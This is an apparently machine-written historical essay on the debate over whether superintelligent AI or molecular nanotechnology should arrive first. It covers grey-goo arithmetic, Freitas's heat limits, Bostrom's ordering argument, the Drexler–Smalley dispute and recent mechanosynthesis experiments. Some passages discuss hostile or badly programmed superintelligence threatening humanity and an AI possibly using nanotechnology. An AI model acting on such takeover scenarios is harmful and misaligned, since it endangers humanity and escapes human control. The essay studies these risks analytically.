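# AI or Nanotechnology First? How the Debate Changed from 2000 to the 2020s

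## What molecular nanotechnology is and why it was feared by 2000

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed technology of molecule-sized machines that would build products, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules precisely. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described it in a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), and a technical one, *Nanosystems* (1992). Nobody has built such machines, and scientists disagree about whether anybody can. Still, around 2000, some writers on the future of technology thought it was the invention most likely to end humanity, and they wanted very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to arrive first as protection. Over the next two decades, AI itself became their main worry and nanotechnology their second. Nanotechnology later came back into the discussion as a tool that a hostile AI might use.

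### Assemblers and nanofactories

The central machine in *Engines of Creation* is the assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's description of it as a box, far smaller than a living cell, that supports a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape, a long molecule whose bumps encode instructions. Conveyors bring in other molecules for fuel and building material. The arm presses each piece against the unfinished object at the spot the tape specifies, and a chemical reaction bonds it there. Chemists use the term mechanosynthesis for making bonds by mechanical pressure in this way. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a solution until they happen to meet.

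Drexler expected the arm to easily perform a million operations a second. Some natural enzymes process almost a million molecules a second, and an arm fifty million times shorter than a human one can swing back and forth about fifty million times as quickly.

*Nanosystems* replaced the lone assembler with a factory. Its raw material is a solution of small organic molecules. A sorting mechanism picks out the right ones and orients them, and mills, which each repeat a single operation, press them together into blocks up to about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Robot arms then join the blocks into progressively larger parts. The process has ten stages, and the machines get bigger and slower at each successive stage. As Freitas and Merkle summarise the design, a desktop factory weighing about a kilogram would turn out a kilogram of product in about an hour. If it could make all its own components,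 it could also make a second factory in about an hour, although no single device inside it could copy itself.

The products would consist largely of diamondoid, which in this literature means any very stiff, densely bonded solid resembling diamond. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 overview by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, gives Drexler's list of expected performance. The list includes placing reactive molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), computers that carry out 10^16 instructions per second per watt, and production systems that double the stock of capital in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. These figures are calculated from physical theory, and nobody has measured any of them. The doubling time matters most for what follows because it would apply to weapons factories too.

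Drexler later called the factory version atomically precise manufacturing. He told GiveWell that he was more confident in his analysis of it than in his earlier account of small mobile assemblers.

Most of what is called "nanotechnology" today is not molecular nanotechnology. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative uses the word for understanding and controlling matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, which includes carbon nanotubes and other nanomaterials that cannot manufacture anything. People have long used the word in different ways. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, published in the summer 1990 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, the journalist Garfinkel reported that the director of a Cornell laboratory used it for making chips at ever smaller scales, a chemist at MIT for organic synthesis, and Drexler for self-replicating microscopic robots. Drexler replied that, as far as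 he could tell, he had brought the term into general use. The fears of 2000 concern only Drexler's meaning, and GiveWell knew of no argument that the other kinds of nanotechnology could cause a global catastrophe.

### The arithmetic of replication

A machine that can build anything its size can build a copy of itself. Drexler estimated that the parts of such a replicator (several arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer) would total fewer than 150 million atoms. He rounded this up to a billion to leave a margin. Placing a million atoms a second, the machine would need 1,000 seconds to copy itself, about as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions.

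Every copy also builds copies, so the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings, and 2^36 is about 68.7 billion. If only the first machine did any building, it would make 36 copies in that time.

If the machines are mostly carbon, 68 billion of them weigh little more than a milligram, but the danger comes from further doubling. After about 66 doublings, a little over 18 hours from the start, they would weigh a ton. After another 40, at about 30 hours, they would weigh as much as all the carbon in living things.

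Drexler himself warned in his 1986 book that artificial "bacteria", tougher than real ones and able to eat anything, could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He noted that people familiar with the subject already used the name "grey goo" for this scenario, in which self-replicating machines consume the living world to make more of themselves.

### What would slow the goo down

This calculation assumes that every copy always has material, energy and room. Freitas tested that assumption in April 2000 in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, which he described as the first systematic attempt to do so. "Ecophagy" means the eating of an ecosystem. He began with a more extreme case, in which a stripped-down replicator of 70 million atoms might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing hindered them, a population of these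 could convert the biosphere into more replicators in about two hours.

Distance is the weakest of the limits he examined. Airborne replicators would travel at about the speed of the wind, 10 metres a second, so goo from a single laboratory would need about a month to cover the Earth. Someone who released it at a million evenly spaced sites would cut that to 40 minutes, so distance would slow an accident much more than an attack.

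The supply of raw material matters more. Living things would give a replicator both carbon and energy, whereas ordinary rock holds far too little energy to run one. But the diamondoid designs of the time also needed sulphur, which is scarce in both living tissue and the Earth's crust. Waiting for enough of it could lengthen the copying time by a factor of up to 41, from 100 seconds to more than an hour. A careful designer might well get round some of these shortages. Slow goo would also have to consume plants faster than they regrow, which Freitas estimates would mean eating between 0.4% and 10% of all biomass every year.

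The limit on which he put most weight is waste heat. Taking molecules apart and rebuilding them as diamondoid gives off energy, and the Earth can shed heat only by radiating it into space. The shortest possible time for the last doubling, in which the goo eats the remaining half of the biosphere, is

t = E / (kT⁴ − S)

where E is the waste heat of that doubling, kT⁴ is the heat the Earth radiates at surface temperature T, and S is the heat it takes in from the sun. A shorter time means a hotter planet. Freitas thought that foreseeable designs would give off about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they built. Drexler had suggested that nearly reversible chemistry might in theory bring this down to 0.1, though no known design came close.

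| Surface temperature during the last doubling | Time needed at 100 MJ/kg | Time needed at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C (about 4°C of warming in this model) | about 19 months | about 14 hours |
| 27°C | about 4 months | about 3 hours |
| 100°C (water boils) | about 12 days | about 17 minutes |

Freitas's best-known figure comes from the first row. Goo that kept global warming to about 4°C, near the threshold at which climate scientists would notice, would need about 20 months to finish. If the goo copies itself every 100 seconds and keeps the Earth at 27°C, the heat limit forces it to slow down when it amounts to only 0.001% of all biomass, and the last 17 doublings take about seven months.

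None of this makes grey goo impossible. Its designer would have to choose between speed and stealth, and the 20-month figure assumes stealth. A designer who did not mind being noticed could finish in weeks, even with wasteful chemistry. The reassurance therefore depends on what people could do after they saw the warming. Readers argued about this on futurist mailing lists in May 2000. McCluskey (2000) doubted that all of the heat would hold the goo back. Yudkowsky (2000), a young writer on AI who became a central figure in the later debate, endorsed an objection by the programmer Hal Finney. Finney argued that a defence that checks every cell on the planet would be among the most sophisticated products of nanotechnology, and that crude goo could destroy the world long before anyone had built such a defence. Bradbury (2000) answered that existing infrared sensors could pick out very small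 hot spots. That addresses how to find the goo, but not how anyone without nanotechnology of their own would get rid of it, which was the harder part of Finney's objection.

### Accident or war

*Engines of Creation* treated grey goo as a possible accident. "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers," Drexler wrote. Most specialists later stopped fearing such an accident. Freitas thought a replicator that could digest every sort of living matter was "highly unlikely" to arise solely by accident, because designing one would take long and deliberate work. He saw a greater near-term risk in much simpler machines that consume one uniform, energy-rich material, such as road tar or tyre rubber.

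The factory design made the accident scenario even less plausible. A nanofactory sits on a desk and runs on prepared chemicals, so it cannot escape into the wild. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology told GiveWell that to turn one into goo, somebody would have to shrink it, make it mobile, equip it to harvest and process raw material in the wild, and put a small computer aboard each unit. This would serve no practical purpose, though Phoenix still expected that someone would eventually try.

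Weapons, on the other hand, are something governments already want. The danger is nanotechnological war ("nanowar" in texts of the time), the large-scale military use of weapons made by molecular nanotechnology. It doesn't require a replicator loose in the wild. A factory that can build another factory within hours can produce an exponentially growing arsenal from cheap materials and a very small industrial base. Phoenix's examples of possible weapons include mosquito-sized machines that deliver poison. A country with a modest lead could make it decisive before its rivals caught up, and rivals who foresaw this would have a reason to race or to strike first. Phoenix doubted that nuclear-style deterrence would hold, because the available attacks and defences would keep changing. Small groups might also use such factories to arm themselves.

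Drexler came to share this ranking. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he complained that talk of runaway machines had diverted attention from serious issues, including strategic competition. He and Phoenix had just published a paper arguing that manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that do not replicate themselves. Both men told GiveWell that runaway replicators remain physically possible. They ranked other dangers higher because they thought those were more likely and would come sooner. Their argument seems sound within limits, but it depends on people's motives as well as on engineering, and it gives little reassurance about someone who wants to destroy everything.

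### Bill Joy and the wider public

Until 2000, few people outside technical and futurist circles had thought much about molecular nanotechnology. That April, *Wired* magazine published a long essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had enjoyed reading *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work any time soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when a physicist friend told him that electronic circuits made from single molecules had become practical.

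In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) grouped together genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (by which he meant intelligent machines). All three involve self-replication. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, "but one bot can become many." Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations, but knowledge alone might be enough for these newer technologies, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years" and an intelligent robot possible by 2030. He repeated Drexler's warning about grey goo at length and added that a simple laboratory accident could set it off. He also saw clear military and terrorist uses, including devices that would attack only one region or one genetically distinct group of people.

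His evidence on timing was thin. A molecular switch is much simpler than a machine that builds other machines, and Joy connected the two mainly by expecting profits from molecular electronics to attract investment in other nanotechnologies. The essay still drew attention. In July, Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, noted that it was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had taken his concerns to CNN. By November, the magazine *Brill's Content* had put Joy on its list of influential people for writing the essay, as Kilty (2000) reported in a hostile commentary, *Bill Joy's Fears*.

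Joy did not believe defences would work. Drexler had proposed an "active shield" made of nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy replied that it might malfunction and attack the biosphere. The only realistic course he saw was what he called relinquishment, in which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of the knowledge behind them, as the United States had done when it gave up biological weapons. Freitas and Merkle objected that a ban would fail and would mostly hold back the responsible groups who might otherwise build defences.

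People who agreed that nobody could stop these technologies could still think about which should come first. A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. If superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology are both coming, and each carries an existential risk, their order may matter a great deal. The ordering question is whether humanity is safer if superintelligence arrives before molecular nanotechnology or after it.

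## 1999 to 2006: the case for building AI before nanotechnology

Yudkowsky (1999) argued that AI had to come before nanotechnology and that people had perhaps ten years to build it. "To avoid losing," he wrote in *The Plan to Singularity*, which set out a strategy for a small group of programmers and donors, "we need to outrace nanotechnology." He thought nanotechnology was the technology "most likely to wipe out the human race", and that AI was the best way to reach "the Singularity", by which he meant using technology to create an intelligence greater than human.

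His plan relied on a seed AI, a program that starts below human level and repeatedly improves its own design, using each gain in intelligence to make the next, until it surpasses humans. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He chose those dates because he thought more destructive technologies might arrive soon afterwards, not because he thought success was most likely then.

### Where the deadline came from

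Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current pace and no other breakthrough sped it up. For molecular nanotechnology, he started from experts' guesses, including a forecast of 2015 that *Wired* had attributed to Drexler, and estimated a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2012. He then moved this date to 2010 or earlier because of reports of laboratory breakthroughs and large investments. He expected AI in 2020 and uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, in 2040. By these estimates, nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI. He thought AI could close the gap because money and programmers can speed up software fairly easily, but that uploading was too far behind.

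To go faster, Yudkowsky proposed an open-source AI project whose early versions would help programmers find errors in their code. Companies would adopt it to cut costs, and the industry that grew up around it would help produce the seed AI. He guessed that about $100,000 would get the work started. His main evidence that anyone could build such a thing was Eurisko, a program by the American researcher Douglas Lenat that had come up with new ideas in game-playing and chip design. After the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence started in July 2000, with him as its main researcher, Yudkowsky decided that a private team might manage without an industry. That autumn the institute guessed that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010.

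He thought the matter was urgent because he expected that once somebody had nanotechnology, powerful organisations would develop its military uses as fast as they could, keep everyone else away from it, and immediately turn to blackmail or attack, while individuals inside and outside them tried to seize control. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limits that helped to prevent nuclear war, and that nanotechnological weapons lack them. He expected these weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened. But he admitted that he found the "specific descent into chaos" hard to visualise. He could find no account of the stages the technology would go through or how long each would take, and he based his forecast mostly on people's motives.

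### The odds he gave in 1999

In March 1999, on a mailing list for futurists, Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". A subscriber who signed himself den Otter quoted the message in his reply, along with these dates:

| Event | Earliest | Most realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnological war | 2003 | before 2015 |
| A seed AI surpasses humans | 2006 | 2020 |
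| An enhanced human becomes the first superintelligence | 2025 | 2040 |

Den Otter, unlike Yudkowsky, thought superintelligence was more dangerous than nanotechnology. He called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", whereas a superintelligence would have everyone completely at its mercy. He argued that a rational person would delay superintelligence until he could become superintelligent himself, and would meanwhile leave Earth, perhaps for Mars.

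Yudkowsky replied the same day that a future with neither danger had practically no chance. He argued that a superintelligence might turn out to be benevolent but grey goo could not, so people should build AI as fast as possible, "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence". Another subscriber, Billy Brown, quoted a message in which Yudkowsky called humanity's treatment by superintelligences a "fifty-fifty coinflip" but still thought good treatment about ten times as likely as all other happy outcomes combined.

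So in 1999 he was arguing that the alternatives to early AI were worse, not that early AI would be safe. Brown also wanted faster progress, but he didn't believe the alternatives were worse. He thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving even without an early seed AI, because change would then come gradually enough for people to cope.

### What to do if nanotechnology came first

Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology already had too long a head start over AI, so *The Plan to Singularity* includes several fallbacks. The first priority was to keep some part of the human species alive, most likely in a survival station in space, because he reasoned that if anyone survived, somebody would eventually write an AI. The station would have to sustain life indefinitely, hold enough people to grow into a viable society, and be out of the line of fire. He expected to need nanotechnology to build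 it, so engineers would have to finish it after nanotechnology arrived but before anyone made weapons with it. He wanted them to do as much of the design as possible in advance.

Yudkowsky rated a "brute-force" seed AI as the most effective fallback. Programmers would design it beforehand, but it could not run until nanotechnology supplied far more powerful computers. It would make up for its crude design by searching through many more possibilities, much as the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by examining enormous numbers of moves. If the program could identify which parts of itself needed improving, it might reach human level by searching, and then go further. Yudkowsky expected such computers to be among the first products of nanotechnology, or perhaps a precondition for it, so the dangerous interval between nanotechnology and AI could be short. He left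 open whether brute force can produce human intelligence, but thought evolution's record made it worth trying.

He had less hope for the other ideas. Attaching tiny devices to someone's neurons might make that person smart enough to write the AI, but devices that work inside a body would probably arrive later than weapons. He also thought that the prospect of nanotechnology might set off a nuclear war. Humanity would probably survive such a war and face the same race again ten or fifty years later, so he suggested storing AI research where it was likely to last, perhaps in Australia.

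### Bostrom's argument

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case more carefully in *Existential Risks* (2002), which ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. Third was the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living, followed by badly programmed superintelligence. An accident with grey goo came sixth. Bostrom offered the order only as a basis for discussion, and it understates his worry about AI because he also listed flawed superintelligence among the disasters that humanity survives with most of its potential lost. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%.

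Bostrom ranked nanotechnology first partly because he, like Finney, thought goo would be easier to build than a defence against it. He therefore expected a period when the weapon existed but the defence did not. If one laboratory had just built an assembler and others were close behind, the only option he saw was to stop the technology from spreading until defences were ready, using force against any country that refused to cooperate.

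That is a desperate policy, and Bostrom doubted that bans on a profitable technology could ever be watertight. He thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive. His name for using that influence was differential technological development: slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the others. In 2003 Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, returned to the case for superintelligence. Together the two papers give this argument:

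1. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take that gamble in any case.
2. A superintelligence could reduce or remove the risk from nanotechnology. It could advise on policy, and it could speed up research so much that the period of vulnerability would be shorter.
3. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risk from superintelligence.
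4. If superintelligence comes first, humanity may therefore face only one gamble. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces the nanotechnology risk and then, if it survives, the superintelligence risk as well.

He concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

Bostrom's call for "great care" differs from Yudkowsky's messages of 1999. Bostrom wanted designers to make friendliness towards people the machine's top goal, and he cited Yudkowsky's newer work on Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI whose goals are good for humanity. He warned that even a well-meaning team could make a mistake and produce a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Care takes time, but he did not say how much delay it would justify.

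### Testing the argument with numbers

A simple calculation shows what the argument needs. The percentages are invented for illustration and are nobody's forecast. Let n be the risk that nanotechnology destroys humanity, a the risk from AI if AI comes early, and b the risk from AI if it comes later, after nanotechnology. Assume that an early superintelligence, if it turns out well, removes n completely. Humanity's chance of survival is then 1 − a if AI comes first and (1 − n)(1 − b) if nanotechnology comes first. AI first is safer when

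1 − a > (1 − n)(1 − b)

| Illustration | n | a | b | Survival, AI first | Survival, nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay makes no difference to AI risk | 20% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 56% |
| Delay makes AI much safer | 20% | 30% | 10% | 70% | 72% |
| Cheap nanocomputers make later AI more dangerous | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Haste makes early AI more dangerous | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 56% |

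If the AI risk is the same on both paths, Bostrom is right for any nanotechnology risk above zero. Building nanotechnology first becomes the better order if people use the extra years to make AI much safer. With n at 20% and a at 30%, this happens once b falls below 12.5%, so the delay would have to remove more than half of the AI risk. A reduction that large would be hard to achieve, but it is not absurd for a problem that hardly anyone had started working on.

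Bostrom acknowledged that anyone who thought it important for superintelligence to grow out of a human mind might want nanotechnology first, because it would make uploading much easier. Yudkowsky gave this argument little weight. In October 1999 Xiaoguang Li summed up the case for AI in a message that Yudkowsky replied to. Li wrote that superhuman minds that arose after nanotechnology would be no more likely to be benevolent than minds designed from scratch. Yudkowsky had also pointed out that turning a human into a superintelligence would take far more advanced nanotechnology than destroying the world would.

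Waiting could even make AI more dangerous, because cheap nanocomputers might let people who barely understood intelligence build a seed AI by brute-force search. Yudkowsky expected such computers to be sold on the open market, where careless groups could buy them as easily as careful ones.

The formula also shows why he could care so little about the odds of AI going well. If n is larger than a, AI first is safer whatever the value of b, even if a delay would make AI perfectly safe. Someone who gives AI a 50% chance of ending badly but thinks nanotechnological war is almost certain should hurry to build AI. His conclusion followed from his premises, but the premise that war was nearly certain was weak. No such war happened before 2015, because nobody had built the weapons. That refutes his dates, but it is weak evidence about how dangerous the weapons would be if they existed.

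The assumption that superintelligence removes all of n is also generous. In 2002 Bostrom claimed only that it "would help diminish other risks". If it removed half the nanotechnology risk, survival with AI first would drop from 70% to 63% in the first two illustrations. He also expected a superintelligence to quickly develop molecular manufacturing, along with weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power. Whether that protects humanity depends on whom the superintelligence serves, and Bostrom warned that its makers might build it to serve only themselves.

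### Kurzweil, Treder and the question of timing

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted much of this reasoning but did not draw Bostrom's conclusion. "Intelligent technology can protect us from rogue nanotechnology," Kurzweil (2006) said in a published lecture, but he could name nothing comparable that would protect people from a hostile intelligence greater than their own. He called that the most daunting challenge of all. His only answer was that AI would emerge from human civilisation, so people should uphold openness and democracy in order that their machines would too, and he conceded that this was not foolproof.

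Kurzweil wanted to defend against nanotechnology with an immune system like Drexler's active shield, which would have to become more intelligent as the attackers did. He had debated its design with Freitas, who proposed to detect hostile machines, quickly design a countermeasure and mass-produce it without any self-replication. Kurzweil thought this would work in the early stages but that the defenders would eventually need to copy themselves. His worst case was a stealth attack, in which replicators first spread unnoticed through the biosphere, using one carbon atom in every thousand trillion, and then multiply everywhere at once. He estimated that this second stage would take about 90 minutes, or some 50 doublings of just under two minutes each. That estimate leaves out Freitas's heat limit, which would make the last doublings far slower. Still, Kurzweil had a point that it would be too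 late to start designing an immune system once such an attack had begun.

Kurzweil described nanotechnology as the next major challenge after biotechnology, followed by human-level AI. He did not propose changing that order by building superintelligence first.

Specialists in nanotechnology risk were unsure which technology would come first. In April 2005 Treder, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, responded on the website of the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, to a new prediction by Lenat, the creator of Eurisko. Lenat now expected a singularity in less than ten years, based on Cyc, a system that held some 3 million statements of fact and would soon collect more by itself. Treder said that his organisation had no expertise in AI but felt safe in calling general-purpose molecular manufacturing likely within ten years. He wrote that "only time will tell" which would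 come first. In either case, he wanted plans for the global management of molecular manufacturing, since an unprepared world might end up with anarchy or tyranny. Neither the singularity nor general-purpose molecular manufacturing had arrived by 2015.

*Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, an essay from the same period, considered runaway AI "quite possibly the first" of the big problems to arrive, because it does not need full molecular manufacturing. That possibility weakens the case for speeding up AI. Yudkowsky wanted to do so because he expected nanotechnology to arrive first otherwise. If AI was going to arrive first anyway, speeding it up would not change the order and would give people less time to make it safe.

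## 2003 to 2021: how nanotechnology became the lesser worry

As late as 2008, people who studied threats to humanity rated nanotechnological weapons at least as dangerous as AI. At a conference in Oxford that July, participants filled in an informal survey that asked for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the median answers, which included these:

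| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Participants rated nanotechnological weapons and AI as the two most likely causes of human extinction, with equal odds, and thought the weapons much more likely than AI to cause a smaller catastrophe. They thought a nanotechnology accident was far less likely than the weapons to end humanity, as Drexler and Phoenix did by then. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the figures with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and this probably inflated the figures most for the dangers that people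 found hardest to believe in.

By 2020, molecular nanotechnology no longer had a separate entry in the best-known list of such estimates. Chemistry and laboratory work are part of the explanation, but the best-documented change was in how people thought about AI.

### The argument with Smalley

The most prominent scientific critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, an American chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. He raised two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. A reaction involves many atoms at once, so a machine that controlled them all would need more fingers than there is room for (the "fat fingers" problem). The atoms would also stick to the fingers and not come off at the right spot (the "sticky fingers" problem).

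Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed with three further letters in December 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange. Drexler said that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules in living cells without them. He said an assembler would press a whole reactive molecule into place, and the atoms in it would stay bonded to their neighbours throughout.

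Smalley responded to that comparison by arguing that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could not build anything chemically unstable in water. Biology has never made steel or a crystal of silicon. He asked Drexler to describe any chemistry he knew of that was as precise as an enzyme's but worked without water.

Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the right molecules together and keep the wrong ones apart, preventing most unwanted reactions. If a step still gave the wrong product, an engineer could change the position, the reactants or the neighbouring atoms, or make something else. Smalley agreed that pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, "but most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He thought very few reactions would work reliably.

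By then Drexler and Smalley's disagreement had narrowed to how many reactions work when a machine presses molecules together, and how reliably. Experiments could settle this, but neither man had any to cite. Both also cared about the answer for reasons beyond chemistry. Smalley was a leading advocate of public spending on nanoscale science and feared that frightening stories would turn people against it. Drexler thought that a country that failed to develop molecular manufacturing would in effect disarm itself.

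### Two official reviews

Britain's Royal Society dismissed the idea in 2004, saying it had found nothing in peer-reviewed journals to suggest that anyone could build such machines. But GiveWell found that only two pages of the Society's report dealt with the subject, and that they cited little beyond the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of a Harvard chemist. Those pages also seemed to be about small mobile assemblers, so it is unclear whether the criticism applies to factories. Drexler told GiveWell that such criticisms rested on misunderstandings of his work.

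In his 2003 letters, Drexler twice called for an independent scientific review, and the US Congress soon ordered something close to one. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) is a chapter of that review, based partly on a workshop of experts in February 2005. The committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of the manufacturing he proposed. It recommended experiments to find out.

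### Shaking and sticking

Richard Jones, a British physicist, made a more detailed case in his book *Soft Machines* (2004). In machines a few nanometres across, heat makes the parts shake constantly (Brownian motion), and parts that touch tend to stick because they have so much surface for their size. The machinery of living cells is soft and uses both effects. Jones doubted that a scaled-down factory with rigid gears and bearings could work despite them.

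Drexler's answer to the shaking is stiffness. If a part behaves like a spring, heat displaces it by a typical distance of

σ = √(k_B T / s)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and s is the part's stiffness. At room temperature, a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre moves about 0.02 nanometres, which is much less than the length of a chemical bond. A part a hundred times softer moves about 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. To deal with sticking, Drexler proposed surfaces with no free bonds, shaped so that their atoms do not lock together as they slide.

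These answers are reasonable for a finished machine, but they don't explain how anyone would build the first one. Drexler preferred to start with a soft device made of biological molecules, which GiveWell describes as a kind of 3D printer accurate to about a nanometre. He said its parts would shake too much to position small molecules. Soft machines would therefore have to lead to stiff ones, and Jones was sceptical about that step.

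It is hard to show that any of this changed how people ranked the risks. Nearly five years after Smalley's letters and two years after the American review, the Oxford participants gave nanotechnological weapons a 5% chance of ending humanity. Most of them were not chemists, and the dispute was unresolved, so they had no strong reason to drop the subject.

### The Nanofactory Collaboration

Freitas and Merkle tried to settle the matter by building a nanofactory. In autumn 2000 they began an informal research effort, which grew to 25 people at 13 institutions in four countries by 2010. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, the goal was a working factory made of diamondoid. They planned to learn to build diamond by mechanosynthesis, then assemble parts under computer control, and then run millions of assembly lines in parallel. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*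 (2023), a critical history by a computational physicist writing as titotal, reports that the group's roadmap scheduled these stages to be finished by 2023 and commercial nanofactories to be on sale by 2030.

Most of the work was simulation. In one study, the group designed a tool to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Friction doesn't help hold or release something that small, so the tool has to bond to the carbon, bond the carbon to the surface, and then break the first bond without breaking the second. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one. The designers attached the carbon to germanium atoms, which hold it less tightly than carbon atoms would. In simulation, lowering the tool was easy, but it took the carbon with it when it pulled away in four runs out of five. A version with silicon instead of germanium failed every time.

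A later paper used a more advanced simulation and found that the germanium tool left the carbon behind every time. titotal found this hard to believe, because leaving the carbon on the surface takes more energy than pulling it off again, but admitted not knowing enough about such simulations to judge. The two results show that the calculations could settle little by themselves.

Only one team in the collaboration did experiments. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had criticised the proposals in a 2004 debate and then agreed to test some of them. His project began in October 2008 with about $3 million for five years. After ten months on diamond, his team had only a few blurred images of the surface. Part of the problem was repairing the microscope's tip. On silicon, researchers can restore a damaged tip by pushing it gently into the surface or applying a pulse of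 voltage. Diamond is too hard for that, so they have to take the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. The team switched to silicon and flipped a tiny mechanical switch with a microscope tip, but it never placed carbon on diamond.

The slow progress is well documented, but it does not prove that the goal is impossible. The collaboration valued all the time and equipment its members contributed from 2001 to 2010 at about $3.8 million. The US government's nanotechnology budget for 2015 alone was more than $1.5 billion, but it included no focused programme on atomically precise manufacturing. Drexler said a lack of agreement about feasibility had held the field back, while Jones told GiveWell that the main obstacle was the difficulty of the science.

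### What experiments have shown since

titotal judged in 2023 that this line of research was "fairly dead", having found hardly any mention of it in the literature after 2013. But some of it had moved into a private company. A researcher's biography in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* says that he joined a firm called Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, and that the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies. The same blog's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) explains that patent applications had taken the place of journal articles. Freitas and Merkle are among the authors of the papers that the company has released since.

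A scanning tunnelling microscope normally maps a surface by moving a sharp metal point over it and measuring a tiny electric current, but nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of the point are arranged. The company's method avoids this problem by putting sharp points of known structure on the surface instead of the probe. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) used a moving probe that ends in a flat silicon crystal, with tall molecules standing on the surface opposite. Each molecule acts as a sharp point and can also react with the crystal. With the voltage at zero, so that motion alone drove the reaction, they removed a chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

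In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) then did on silicon what the collaboration had once hoped to do on diamond. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the surface and pressed a pair of carbon atoms into the gap, again using a tool that holds the carbon by a germanium atom. This worked in 184 of 197 tries, or 93%. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, and made chains of four carbon atoms by adding second pairs to earlier ones. Completing a second chain next to an existing one was harder and worked in 27 of 32 tries.

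*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind only 54% of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The germanium-carbon and carbon-silicon bonds are almost exactly equal in strength, so small differences determine which one breaks. The team then built a tool with shorter legs and replaced the germanium with carbon, which holds the cargo more tightly. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 tries.

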